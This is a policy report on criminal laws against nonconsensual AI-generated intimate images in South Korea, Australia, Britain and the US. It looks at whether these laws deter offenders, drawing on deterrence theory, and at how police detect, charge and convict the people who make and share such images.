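# Does criminalising synthetic intimate imagery deter it, and should AI law target misusers or developers?

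## Synthetic intimate images and the laws against making and sharing them

Synthetic intimate imagery means sexual or nude images or video of a real person that have been fabricated or altered with AI or editing software. The term usually refers to images made or shared without that person's consent, which are the focus of the laws and the research. Making or sharing them without consent is a form of image-based sexual abuse, which covers taking, making, sharing or threatening to share intimate images, real or synthetic, without consent. South Korea, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all passed criminal laws against nonconsensual synthetic imagery since 2020, but people in all four countries still make and share it.

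The popular word for these images is "deepfake", after a Reddit user who in 2017 posted videos that put celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. The phrase "deepfake pornography" followed, and researchers object to both words. Fedorczyk's *The EU approach to non-consensual sexual deepfakes* argues that "pornography" hides the lack of consent and so invites people to treat abuse as a kind of ordinary adult material. Graham's *Fake Images, Real Harm* (2025) adds that the word suggests the victim was complicit and draws attention to how explicit an image is rather than to the harm. *Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) Abuse* (Matlach, Oehmig and von Bredow, 2026) objects that "deepfake" names a deep-learning technique, which leaves out images made in other ways. Nobody has settled on a replacement. Graham prefers "non-consensual intimate deepfakes", because the public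 knows "deepfake" better than "synthetic imagery". American legislators wrote "digital forgery" into federal law, and British legislators chose "purported intimate image".

### Where the images come from, and whom they target

The imagery comes from three kinds of tool. Nudification apps are built or marketed to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. General image generators make or edit pictures of any sort, and some users make sexual images with them where the safeguards are weak. The best-known case is Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, which people used to produce sexualised edits of real people. The law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) credits that controversy with pushing the British government to act. The third kind is altered open-weight models. Anybody can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, and some people retrain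 these models to produce sexual images and share the altered versions. The original developer cannot recall those copies or see what people do with them.

The categories overlap, since a nudification app may be little more than a simple interface to a model that somebody else built. Matlach and colleagues write that these tools all require almost no skill and work quickly and at scale.

Most of the people in the images are women. The two most often repeated figures, both of which Fedorczyk cites, come from industry counts. Deeptrace, a company that studied deepfakes, found in 2019 that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that all of those targeted women. Security Hero found in 2023 that 98% were pornographic and that 99% of those targeted women. Both counts cover videos on the open web, so they are weak evidence about fake nudes of classmates shared in private chats. The 98%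 figure counts sexually explicit videos, and Fedorczyk is guessing, reasonably, that all of them were non-consensual.

The gender skew does seem particular to fakes. Matlach and colleagues report a large representative survey in which nearly equal shares of women (22.3%) and men (22.7%) had experienced image-based sexual abuse of any kind, although women reported worse effects. The rate was 38.5% among LGBTQ+ respondents and 33% among people under 35. Graham draws the same contrast between fakes and image-based abuse overall from other studies. A face-swap can also have a second victim, because the body usually belongs to a sex worker, who did not agree to that use of it either.

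Researchers and authorities most often identify the offenders as men and as people the victim knows, such as partners, friends, relatives and, increasingly, other pupils at school. This may partly reflect who gets caught, because a victim can name an acquaintance far more easily than an anonymous stranger.

### Four parties a law can address

A legislature that wants to reduce synthetic intimate imagery can regulate the user, the platform, the supplier or the developer. The user makes, requests, shares or threatens to share an image. A misuse offence is a criminal law that punishes the user for a specified harm without restricting the tool. The platform, such as a social network or an image-sharing site, hosts or carries the image. The supplier, most clearly the company behind a nudification app, offers the tool to the public. The developer built the underlying model and may not know that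 the supplier exists. A developer duty is a legal obligation on either the developer or the supplier to prevent or limit specified harms.

One company can fill several of these roles. Elon Musk's company xAI develops the model behind Grok and supplies the tool, and users can make and post the images on X. With an altered open-weight model, the original developer, the person who retrained the model, the operator of the app and the user may all be strangers in different countries.

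Laws against tools for generating synthetic intimate images are newer and far less common than laws against misusing them. In England and Wales, making or supplying such a tool has been a crime since 29 June 2026 under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Minnesota has passed a ban on nudification technology, which xAI is challenging in court. *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (Masnick, 2026) argues that xAI has good reason to do so.

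### The misuse offences

Of the four countries, South Korea legislated first at national level. In 2020 its National Assembly added an article on fabricated sexual images to the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes, and in 2024 it widened the article considerably. Australia's federal offence comes from the Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024, which sits beside state laws such as Victoria's. The English and Welsh offences are all in the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, where Parliament inserted them in stages: the *Online Safety Act 2023* added sharing and threatening to share, and the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added creating and requesting. In the United States the federal crime is in U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Images of children mostly fall under separate and heavier laws on child abuse material. Where the victim is an adult,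 the main offences are these:

| Place | Conduct | Mental element | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Making or distributing | Intent; until October 2024, making also required a purpose of distributing | 7 years or 50 million won (5 years before October 2024) | 25 June 2020; widened 16 October 2024 |
| South Korea | Possessing, buying, storing or viewing | Intent | 3 years or 30 million won | 16 October 2024 |
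| South Korea | Threatening with a synthetic image | Intent | Prison term with a minimum of 1 year | 16 October 2024 |
| Australia (federal) | Transmitting online or by phone | Knowledge that the person does not consent, or recklessness about it | 6 years; 7 if the sender also made or altered the image | 3 September 2024 |
| Victoria | Making, distributing or threatening to distribute | Intent | 3 years | 30 July 2023 |
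| England and Wales | Sharing | Intent, without reasonable belief in consent; a graver form requires intent to distress or a purpose of sexual gratification | 6 months; 2 years for the graver form | 31 January 2024 |
| England and Wales | Threatening to share | Intent that the victim, or someone who knows the victim, will fear it, or recklessness about that | 2 years | 31 January 2024 |
| England and Wales | Creating or requesting | Intent, without reasonable belief in consent | 6 months | 6 February 2026 |
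| United States (federal) | Publishing online | Knowing publication that is meant to cause harm or does cause it | 2 years | 19 May 2025 |
| United States (federal) | Threatening to publish | Intent to intimidate, coerce, extort or distress | 18 months | 19 May 2025 |

The laws differ most on whether it is a crime to make an image and keep it private. South Korean prosecutors had to prove that the maker intended to distribute the image until the National Assembly removed that requirement in 2024. England and Wales have also criminalised making an image without intent to distribute it since February 2026. The Australian federal offence still requires transmission and treats making the image only as an aggravating factor, while the US federal offence covers only publishing an image or threatening to do so. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on his phone therefore commits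 a crime in Seoul, in London and, under Victorian state law, in Melbourne, but he does not commit the Australian or US federal offence.

The European Union's Directive 2024/1385 also takes the narrower approach, requiring member states to criminalise sharing by 2027 but, as Matlach and colleagues note, not creation. Fedorczyk objects that the directive sets thresholds beyond lack of consent, which will exclude some victims. Like the laws, surveys of perpetration differ on whether creating an image counts if nobody else sees it.

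The English offence of requesting is unusually broad. A person commits it even if nobody ever makes the image, and wherever in the world the recipient of the request is. The request need not be addressed to anyone in particular, so a forum post is enough. Agreeing to someone else's offer also counts. The offence therefore covers people who commission an image from a stranger abroad whom the British police have little chance of arresting. Of the four countries, only South Korea punishes merely possessing or viewing a synthetic image of an adult under the offences in the table. In the other three, these particular laws do not cover viewers, who presumably far outnumber makers.

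Laws also differ in what a prosecutor must prove about the offender's state of mind. In England and Wales, the basic offences require only that the person acted intentionally and without a reasonable belief in consent, though someone who creates or requests an image has a defence if they prove a "reasonable excuse". The government must review that defence within two years. The American federal offence requires more. The image must have been published without consent, and the publication must have been intended to cause psychological, financial or reputational harm or have caused it. The image must not show a matter of public concern or something the person depicted voluntarily exposed in public or commercially. Where the victim is a minor, the prosecutor must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse somebody, and the maximum sentence rises to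 three years.

The federal definition of a digital forgery also requires that a reasonable person, viewing the image as a whole, find it indistinguishable from an authentic one. A crude fake may therefore fall outside the statute even if it humiliates its target.

The statutory maximum sentences range from six months to seven years (South Korea's threat offence sets only a minimum), and they do not consistently depend on whether the image is synthetic or real. Congress set the same maximum for publishing a forgery as for publishing a real intimate image, but a lower maximum for threatening to publish a forgery (18 months) than for threatening to publish a real image (two years). An American court must also order restitution to the victim and forfeiture of property used in the crime, which could include the offender's computer. The English creation offence has the lowest maximum in the table,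 six months, which will rise to 51 weeks if a 2003 sentencing provision ever comes into force. Only the lower courts try this offence. Charges for such offences must normally be brought within six months, but here Parliament allowed up to three years from the act, provided that charges come within six months of the prosecutor having enough evidence. The longer limit matters because a victim may discover an image only long after it was made.

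American state law is harder to summarise, and published counts measure different things. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019 Present* counted 46 states with laws on sexually explicit deepfakes by 9 January 2026, but some of those laws cover only child abuse material, and just 18 states had legislated on both that and images of adults. 404 Media's *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now* counted Michigan as the 48th state in August 2025, but its total included deepfake laws on any subject. The most useful figure here, though less exact, comes from MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026), which reports that over half of the states make non-consensual explicit deepfakes a crime, with penalties that vary widely.

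Some states go further than Congress. Michigan punishes making an image without the subject's written consent as well as sharing it, and the offence can be a felony. According to WashU Law's *Explicit Images*, the federal act does not override such state laws. California extended its existing law on intimate images to cover AI, while Louisiana wrote a separate one. Another federal bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims sue. It passed the Senate in January 2026, but CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* described it as stalled in the House in November.

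Anyone testing whether these laws work has to choose a start date with care. Parliament passed the English offence of creating synthetic intimate images in the summer of 2025, but it had no legal force until 6 February 2026. Davies-Jones (2026), in *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images*, told the chair of the House of Commons Justice Committee that a minister had signed the regulations setting that date on 15 January. In the months before the offence took effect, a person who followed the news could have believed that creating such images was already a crime. The Grok controversy broke just before the start date, which makes it hard to separate any effect of the law from the effect of the publicity.

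### Removal duties on platforms

The TAKE IT DOWN Act also requires covered platforms to give people a clear way to report intimate images of themselves published without their consent. A platform must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. Congress gave platforms a year to prepare, and the duty began on 19 May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces the duty, opened a website for complaints that day. The week before, it had written to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and X, to remind them of the deadline (FTC, 2026). According to FTC guidance, the duty covers social media, messaging, and image and video sharing services. A platform that mistakenly removes a lawful image is not liable if it acted in good faith, which gives companies a reason to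 remove images when in doubt.

Britain followed with a similar rule, which took effect on 29 June 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) describes a 48-hour limit that applies to search services as well as social platforms. A company commits a crime if it defies a formal decision on intimate images from Ofcom, the communications regulator.

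The American and British removal duties both begin when someone reports an image. Under the American act, the victim, or someone acting for her, has to find the image, identify it well enough for the platform to locate it, and sign a written request. Removal can limit how far an image spreads and how long it stays up, but it does not directly affect whether someone makes one. It also cannot help a victim who does not know the image exists.

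### The question these laws raise

Some supporters of the misuse offences give reasons besides deterrence. Graham concedes that criminal law by itself will not solve the problem, but argues that it can shape attitudes before the conduct becomes normal online. Fedorczyk makes a similar point about the law's power to communicate. These arguments support the offences even if they stop few people in the short run, but do not show whether the offences reduce the number of images, or whether the next law should create another offence for users or impose a duty on the companies that make the tools.

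People still make and share synthetic intimate images where doing so is a crime, but this does not prove that punishing users has no effect, just as continued theft does not prove that laws against theft have none. Some people do take it as proof, and argue that the law should turn to suppliers and developers instead. The relevant questions are how much more of the imagery there would be without the offences, and whether duties on suppliers and developers would reduce it further.

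## How a criminal law deters, and the separate steps it depends on

Deterrence happens when someone who would otherwise have made or shared an image decides against it because of the legal consequences he expects. The standard account of that decision comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to get more out of it than out of spending his time in some other way. On this view offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else, and only their costs and benefits differ. Becker wrote the value of an offence to the offender as:

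expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, Y is the offender's income from the offence, f is the punishment converted into an equivalent loss of income, and U is the value the person puts on each outcome. Y includes what Becker called psychic income. For a man who fakes a nude picture of a colleague, the gain is probably nearly all psychic income, in the form of sexual gratification, revenge, or standing among his friends. Raising p or f makes the offence worth less to him. Whether he gives it up depends on how much he wanted to commit it in the first place, so a modest rise in risk should mostly affect people who were almost indifferent about offending.

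Criminologists add the speed of punishment to its probability and severity, an idea that goes back to Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century founders of deterrence theory. Speed is the least studied of the three, and theorists disagree about whether delay weakens deterrence. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, points out that a person might rationally prefer to get a prison sentence over with, so delay does not obviously make prison less frightening. Ashworth, in *The Common Sense and Complications of General Deterrent Sentencing*, argues by contrast that people discount distant and uncertain penalties, especially if they live for immediate satisfaction. If Ashworth is right, England's three-year limit for charging people who create images weakens deterrence, because some of them will face punishment long after the act.

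Criminologists also stress that p and f affect a decision only through what the person believes them to be. *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses* gives the example of a city that punishes 5% of its drug offenders each year. An ordinary company employee there who sells small amounts of cannabis to help with household bills, and who belongs to no gang, has reasons to think his own risk is higher or lower than 5%. Deterrence can work without perceived risk matching the true figure, but changing the true figure will have no effect unless the two are connected. For this reason, the criminologists Zimring and Hawkins, quoted in *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, thought of a deterrent threat as "a form of advertising".

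### The expected sanction as a product

Becker's p hides a good deal. Nagin breaks it into a series of conditional probabilities: that police catch the offender, that prosecutors charge him once police have caught him, that a court convicts him once charged, and that it then imposes a sanction. For synthetic intimate imagery the series has to start earlier. A burglary victim comes home to a broken window, but the subject of a fake nude may never learn that it exists. A version that suits this offence is:

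expected sanction = chance of discovery × chance of a report × chance of identification × chance of conviction × penalty

Each chance is conditional on the previous step. For example, the chance of identification is the chance that police identify the offender once someone has reported the image.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone other than the maker discovers 20% of images, 25% of those discoveries lead to a report, police identify the offender in 40% of reported cases, and courts convict half of the people identified. Multiplying these gives 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.01, or one conviction for every hundred images. If the maximum sentence is 300 days in prison and judges always impose it, the expected sanction for making an image is 3 days.

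Doubling the maximum to 600 days would leave the chance of conviction at 1% and raise the expected sanction to 6 days. Doubling the chance of discovery from 20% to 40%, with the maximum still at 300 days, would raise the expected sanction by the same amount, because the chance of conviction would rise to 2%, and 2% of 300 days is also 6 days.

Doubling the maximum sentence costs much less than doubling the rate of discovery, because it takes only a line in a statute, while discovery takes staff, tools and the cooperation of platforms. But judges seldom impose the maximum, so in practice the change may achieve much less than the example suggests. Becker noted that if offenders cared only about the expected sanction, the cheapest policy would be to catch almost nobody and punish those few very severely, which would save on police, judges and juries. He suggested that these savings may explain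 why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with low rates of capture, and that they create constant political pressure to underspend on police and make up for it with long sentences.

The multiplication also limits the effect of reforms late in the process. In the example, a perfect conviction rate would only double the expected sanction, since 98 of every 100 offenders never reach a court. Losses on this scale are normal for crime in general. Robinson and Darley (2004), in *Does Criminal Law Deter?*, compiled American figures from around 2000 for seven serious offences, from theft to murder. Of roughly 25 million offences, about 40% came to police attention, 9% led to an arrest and 1.3% to a felony conviction. The last figure excludes convictions for lesser crimes, so it somewhat understates how often courts punished offenders.

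### Why certainty seems to matter more than severity

Offenders seem to respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity. Tyler (2024), summarising a large literature, ranks likelihood as the strongest influence on behaviour, followed by speed and then severity. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reviewed two decades of economic research and found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing, but far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) makes the strongest claim, calling the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". But it draws on an essay by Nagin, so it does not independently confirm Nagin's view.

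The evidence on severity comes partly from cases where the penalty jumps and little else changes. In Florida, offenders face much harsher punishment once they turn 18 and move to the adult courts. Lee and McCrary, whose work Nagin reviews, looked for a drop in offending at that age and found one so small that it could easily have been chance. A study of Richmond, Virginia, found no apparent deterrent effect from much longer federal sentences for gun crime. California's "three strikes" law, under which a third qualifying conviction meant 25 years or more in prison, did have an effect. People with two qualifying convictions had about 20% fewer arrests than a similar group with only one. But the researchers calculated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented would have.

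The best studies of how the certainty of punishment affects crime use changes in policing that were unrelated to the crime rate. When the American government raised its terrorism alert level in 2002 and 2003, Washington put perhaps 50% more police around the National Mall, and crime there fell. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at some of the city's highest-crime locations, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13% compared with similar locations that got no extra patrols.

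Studies usually find that making an already long sentence longer achieves little, but it would be too strong to say that severity has no effect. *Crime and punishment in times of pandemics* notes that several recent studies with strong causal methods found that penalties significantly reduce crime or reoffending.

One explanation for the difference, Becker's, is that offenders like risk. In the worked example, doubling the chance of discovery sends two people in a hundred to prison for 300 days, while doubling the sentence sends one person for 600. The expected loss is 6 days either way, but the longer sentence is the bigger gamble. A cautious person would fear it more, so if offenders respond more to the higher chance of conviction, they must, in Becker's terms, prefer risk. Mathematically, they respond more to the chance of conviction when the last unit of punishment hurts less than the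 average unit.

That condition can hold even for people who don't enjoy taking risks. Robinson and Darley cite psychological findings that prisoners adapt, so the hundredth day in prison feels less bad than the first. Doubling a sentence therefore less than doubles the suffering. Prisoners may also remember a sentence mainly by its worst moment and its end, and give little weight to its length.

Nagin's explanation is that much of the harm to an offender comes from the arrest itself. Family and friends find out, and the offender may lose a job or social standing whatever the court does later. Nagin therefore narrows the usual claim about certainty. The evidence supports a deterrent effect from the certainty of *apprehension*, but there is very little evidence on whether a higher chance of conviction after arrest deters anyone. In the formula, doubling the chance of discovery has the same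 effect as doubling the chance of conviction, which may not be true in practice. The difference could matter a lot for synthetic intimate imagery, since a teenager who has faked pictures of classmates may fear his parents and school finding out far more than he fears going to court. Ashworth cites a German study of 15- to 17-year-olds that fits this. The severity of punishment made no difference to their offending, even when it meant detention, but believing that detection was likely did restrain some of them.

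It is uncertain how far this applies to fake images, because most of the evidence that a higher chance of being caught deters crime concerns police whom a would-be offender can see. Nagin thinks police deter mainly as "sentinels", whose presence stops a crime from starting, and finds only limited evidence that solving more crimes afterwards has the same effect. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud changed much less. Making a fake nude at home is like fraud in this respect, because a police patrol would not see it happening.

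A Danish study of DNA records is probably a better guide, because it concerns identification after the crime. Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders*, used a large expansion of Denmark's database to compare offenders whom the police registered with those they did not. Registration made the police more likely to identify a person who offended again, and it cut reoffending within a year by up to 42%. They estimated that a 1% higher chance of detection reduces crime by more than 2%, a large effect that required no visible patrols. But these were known offenders who presumably realised that the police now held their DNA, and few people who are thinking of making a fake nude get such a personal warning.

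Another reason to be careful in applying the research on severity here is that it mostly compares long sentences with longer ones, whereas a new misuse offence creates a penalty where there was none, or where only older laws applied. Nagin draws crime against sentence length as a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens. On such a curve, raising South Korea's maximum from five years to seven could have almost no effect even if creating the offence in 2020 had a considerable one. Robinson and Darley likewise accept that having a criminal justice system deters crime, but doubt that adjusting its rules deters much more.

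### Four explanations for a law that seems not to deter

Continued offending under a ban can have at least four different explanations, and they call for different remedies.

People may not know the law, and a penalty they have never heard of cannot deter them. Ashworth cites interviews in which imprisoned burglars typically had not known the likely sentence when they committed their crimes. With synthetic imagery, a person might not know that there is an offence or, in England, might wrongly assume that it covers only sharing. Someone who does know the law might still believe that the police never enforce it. Publicity can remedy ignorance, but it has to reach the people likely to offend, who may not read legal news.

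The police may not find the offenders, perhaps because victims never learn of the images, or because they report them but the police cannot identify who is behind an anonymous account. In that case, people could know the law and still reasonably ignore it. A higher maximum sentence does not solve this problem, but better detection or access to platforms' records might.

The law may also fail to deter if the police find offenders but few are punished. Prosecutors may drop cases because they lack time or cannot prove the required state of mind. The remedies are more money for prosecutors and courts, or an offence that is easier to prove. But if Nagin is right about the informal consequences of arrest, this failure may weaken deterrence less than a low rate of detection does.

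Finally, people may know the law, believe they are likely to be punished, and go ahead anyway. They may be acting on impulse, or may want the image badly enough to accept the likely punishment. Ashworth notes that some offenders regard prison as a normal part of life or even a badge of honour. Deterrence proper fails only when people act despite a threat they know about and believe. In the other cases, people did not know about the threat or did not believe it, so their behaviour is little evidence of how they would respond to a credible one.

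A country can have all of these problems at once, and researchers cannot tell them apart using offending figures alone. They also need evidence about what potential offenders believe, and records of how many cases get through each stage from discovery to sentence. Even those records miss the people who were deterred. Nagin points out that arrests per reported crime measure the risk only for crimes that people went on to commit, which leaves out anyone who judged an opportunity too dangerous to take. A law could therefore deter many people even if the remaining offenders, the ones researchers and journalists can see, appear indifferent to it.

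### Other ways a criminal law can reduce harm

A criminal offence can also change what people think is acceptable. Ashworth describes creating a crime as both declaring with authority that the conduct is wrong and threatening to punish anyone who engages in it. The declaration can influence someone who never considers the risk of arrest. A boy who thinks of faked nudes as a prank may come to see them as sexual abuse, or his friends may, and stop laughing. *How the war on drunk driving was won*, in *Works in Progress*, presents the campaign against drink-driving as a success of this kind. On that account, deterrence built up a moral stigma that made the offence rare, and the police could then concentrate on the few who still committed it.

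A criminal law's influence on norms depends on people respecting the law. Robinson and Holcomb argue that criminal law helps people internalise its norms when its rules match the community's sense of justice, and that it loses this influence when people see it failing to do justice. An offence that covers conduct most people already find contemptible is therefore more likely to have this influence. But if victims report the offence and the police never act, people could conclude that the conduct does not much matter. Norms also change slowly and for many reasons, which makes the law's effect on them hard to measure. A fall in offending five years after a new law might come from the law, or from school lessons and news coverage that would have happened anyway.

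Imprisonment prevents crimes by keeping the offender away from the people and equipment he needs, which criminologists call incapacitation. Its value depends on how much of the harm a few people cause. Locking up one person who fulfils hundreds of requests for fake images could prevent a great deal if nobody takes over the customers, while locking up a pupil who made one picture on a dare would prevent very little. In England, the maximum sentence for creating an image is six months, which limits the effect. Prison also doesn't seem to reform people. Nagin and colleagues concluded that it leaves later offending unchanged or slightly increases it, compared with sentences served in the community. Confiscating an offender's devices might incapacitate him more cheaply, although he can buy new ones.

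An offence also gives other people grounds to act. Police generally need to suspect a crime before they can arrest someone or search his phone, so without an offence they may be unable to help a victim even if they believe her. Once a law makes an image illegal, a platform that forbids illegal content can remove it under its own rules, and a school or employer has firmer grounds for discipline. None of this requires the offender to have weighed the risks beforehand. An arrest can stop ongoing abuse, and quick removal can keep an image from spreading, even if the person who made it would do the same again.

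### The case for the offence without deterrence

Even if none of these effects turned out to be large, many people would still want the offence, because they think that someone who deliberately makes or spreads a sexual fake of another person without her consent has wronged her and deserves punishment. Philosophers call this a desert-based justification. Andreas von Hirsch, whom Ashworth quotes, holds that punishment involves censure as well as prevention. Censure matters to victims in particular, because a conviction is a public acknowledgement that somebody wronged them. Victims who are told that the act isn't illegal don't get that acknowledgement.

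Desert supports having the offence, but it also limits the sentence, because it requires punishment to be proportionate to the harm done and the offender's blame. Ashworth objects to courts giving one offender a longer sentence to frighten others, especially when that offender had no warning of the increase, because this uses him merely as a means to other people's safety. A legislature that relies on desert therefore cannot keep raising the maximum sentence just because offending continues.

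Political debate mixes the two kinds of justification. The Sentencing Council's *Reconceptualising the effectiveness of sentencing* observes that some people use "deterrence" to say that conduct is harmful and ought to be a crime. A minister who promises that a new law will deter deepfakes may mean little more than that, and a change in the number of images would neither prove nor refute such a moral claim. But if the minister means that fewer people will make the images, that is a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

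## How offenders are detected, charged and convicted

Someone who makes a synthetic intimate image risks punishment only if another person learns of the image and tells the police, who must then identify the maker. South Korean police publish detailed figures on what happens after a report, but what happens before one is much harder to measure. The first cases from the United States and Australia show how individual investigations went.

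### Why many images never come to light

Making a synthetic intimate image is a crime in South Korea and in England and Wales even if the maker never shares it, but police have no routine way of learning about an image that stays on the maker's phone. The woman in it doesn't know it exists, and it isn't on a platform where someone else could find and report it.

Sharing an image makes discovery more likely, but people often share in closed chat groups whose members all have a reason to keep quiet. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a report on deepfake sex crimes for Gyeonggi Province's women and family foundation, describes two Seoul National University graduates who targeted 61 women from July 2021 to April 2024. The two made about 2,000 sexual fakes and posted them in dozens of Telegram chat rooms that they ran.

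Victims who find out often do so by chance. The news site Context reported that an American engineering student, identified by the pseudonym Taylor Klein, learned she was in a pornographic video only because a friend told her. She thought the friend was mistaken, then found half a dozen explicit clips online.

Other victims find out because the offender wants them to. An Australian man emailed fake nudes of pupils to their school's office, and an American sent fake videos of a woman to her co-workers. Because offenders like these largely reveal their own crimes, prosecuted cases probably overrepresent people who harass their victims or post in public, and are a poor guide to people who keep the images to themselves.

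A victim who knows about an image may still not go to the police. According to 백 and 박, many in South Korea gave up on reporting because they assumed that the police would never catch the offender. Between January and 6 September 2024, the Korean education ministry counted 434 reports of synthetic sexual images in schools, and 350 of those cases went to the police. Since the police usually learned of cases that schools knew about, most of the cases they missed were probably never reported to a school either.

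### Working out who made an image

A victim can sometimes guess who made an image, because few people had access to the photograph behind it. The police told Klein that nobody had broken a law, so she searched websites and forums herself and eventually identified a former friend, who had targeted many other students too. Campaigners told Context that makers are very hard to trace because many switch between virtual private networks, which hide a user's internet address. That account dates from before most of the current laws. A new offence would have changed what the police told Klein, but it would not have made him technically easier to trace.

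Encrypted messaging is another obstacle, because a company that cannot read the messages it carries can neither notice an illegal image nor give the police a copy. A closed chat room has a similar effect even without strong encryption, since nobody outside the group sees what members post.

The records that would identify an account holder are often held abroad. Korean police sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and got answers to about 58% of them, though an answer may not contain anything useful (Jung, 2026, *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*). An official at the Korean content regulator said that overseas sites also rarely comply with removal requests. The regulator can ask Korean internet providers to block a page, which makes the image harder to see in Korea but does not identify the person who posted it.

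Countries can speed up these exchanges by treaty. The main treaty, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, sets out how members preserve electronic evidence and pass it to each other. By November 2025, 81 countries had ratified it. South Korea was invited to join by the Council of Europe in 2023 but has not yet done so. Joining would not solve the problem entirely, because a company can be based in a non-member country or may have kept no records.

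### Where police get their leads

Most leads seem to come from victims, and their quality depends on how the offender behaved. A woman who gets threatening calls from a former partner can give the police a name and the evidence on her phone, but one who finds her face on an anonymous page has only the page to show them.

Platforms are a second source, mostly where the images show children. In January 2025 an Ohio task force received several tips through a national reporting line about a man's activity on a messaging app. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, reports in *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison for using AI* that the man was using AI to turn pictures of real children he had access to into abuse material, and that a court sentenced him to 14 years. American law requires online services to report child abuse material that they become aware of, but not fakes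 of adults. Even a platform that removes a fake of an adult under the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not have to tell the police who posted it.

Undercover police can reach closed groups that no victim knows about. Since September 2021, South Korea has allowed police to use concealed identities in cases involving children, and the National Assembly's 2024 amendments extended this to digital sex crimes against adults.

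One such inquiry led to the arrest of a serving police officer in Seoul on 16 September 2026. Police in Busan were investigating a Telegram chat room where members allegedly shared explicit deepfakes. A court approved an undercover operation in December 2025, and an investigator followed the room for several months before identifying the officer as a suspected distributor. Jung (2026), in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*, reports that the search warrant concerned just three images, but police found about 5,600 illegal files, including some 2,600 deepfakes, when they examined his phone and other belongings.

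Police allege that he used AI apps to make more than 400 sexual deepfakes of people he knew between March 2022 and July 2026, and he has reportedly confessed. If so, he went undetected for most of four years, including more than two as a police officer. Before he joined the force, prosecutors had suspended an indictment against him over a similar offence, choosing not to put him on trial, but that earlier contact with the law apparently did not stop him.

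The police found him because he allegedly shared some images, and only then discovered the ones he had made. His case suggests that when the law covers private creation, prosecutors can charge a suspect with much more, but police are likely to find few new suspects through it.

The companies that supply the tools could in principle fill this gap. The operator of an online nudification app may hold a user's account name, payment details, IP address and uploaded photograph. If the user never shared the resulting image, the operator may be the only outside party with evidence of it. But a supplier may keep no records or ignore foreign police, and someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer leaves no records with any supplier. James Strahler, the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone. Records of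 what he made, if they existed, could have been spread across dozens of companies. Police found him through victims' complaints rather than through the suppliers.

### South Korea's enforcement record

South Korean police ran a special crackdown on sexual deepfakes from 28 August 2024 to the end of March 2025, after the discovery of Telegram rooms where members shared fakes of people they knew. The wider offences passed by the National Assembly took effect on 16 October 2024. Police also ran a crackdown on all digital sex crimes from November 2024 to October 2025.

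The figures up to October 2024 come from 백 and 박, and those for the following year from Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025) and The Korea Herald. The daily rates are calculated from these figures.

| Period | Reports of deepfake sex crimes | Reports per day | People apprehended | Share in their teens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 156 | 0.4 | 78 | 65% |
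| 2022 | 160 | 0.4 | 85 | 61% |
| 2023 | 180 | 0.5 | 120 | 76% |
| 1 January to 25 October 2024 | 964 | 3.2 | 506 | 81% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 1,827 | 5.0 | 1,438 | 62% |

News reports often cite two other numbers from the last period that are easy to misread. The first is 1,553, the number of cases reported under the article on fabricated sexual images. The total of 1,827 also includes deepfakes of children, which fall under the law on child abuse material. The second is 3,557, the number of people apprehended for digital sex crimes of every kind, including secret filming. Police took 221 of them into custody.

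Teenagers made up 47.6% of the 3,557 people, but about 62% (895) of the suspects in deepfake cases. Another 30% of these suspects were in their twenties. The teenage share fell from 81%, possibly because police were reaching more adults. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that fewer teenagers were offending, since the number of teenage suspects more than doubled from 411 in the first ten months of 2024.

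The most recent results cover all digital sex crimes together. Police apprehended 3,430 people in the crackdown that ended in October 2026 (김, 2026, *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거*). That is slightly fewer than in the previous year's crackdown, but this one was 16 days shorter. Police apprehended just under ten people a day in both, so the rapid growth in arrests seems to have stopped.

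### What a rise in arrests can mean

Arrests rise when more people offend, but also when more victims come forward, police put more officers on the same cases, or a wider law covers conduct that was previously legal. South Korea probably experienced all of these at once. The Korea Herald reports that police attributed the increase partly to better AI tools and partly to the broader offence.

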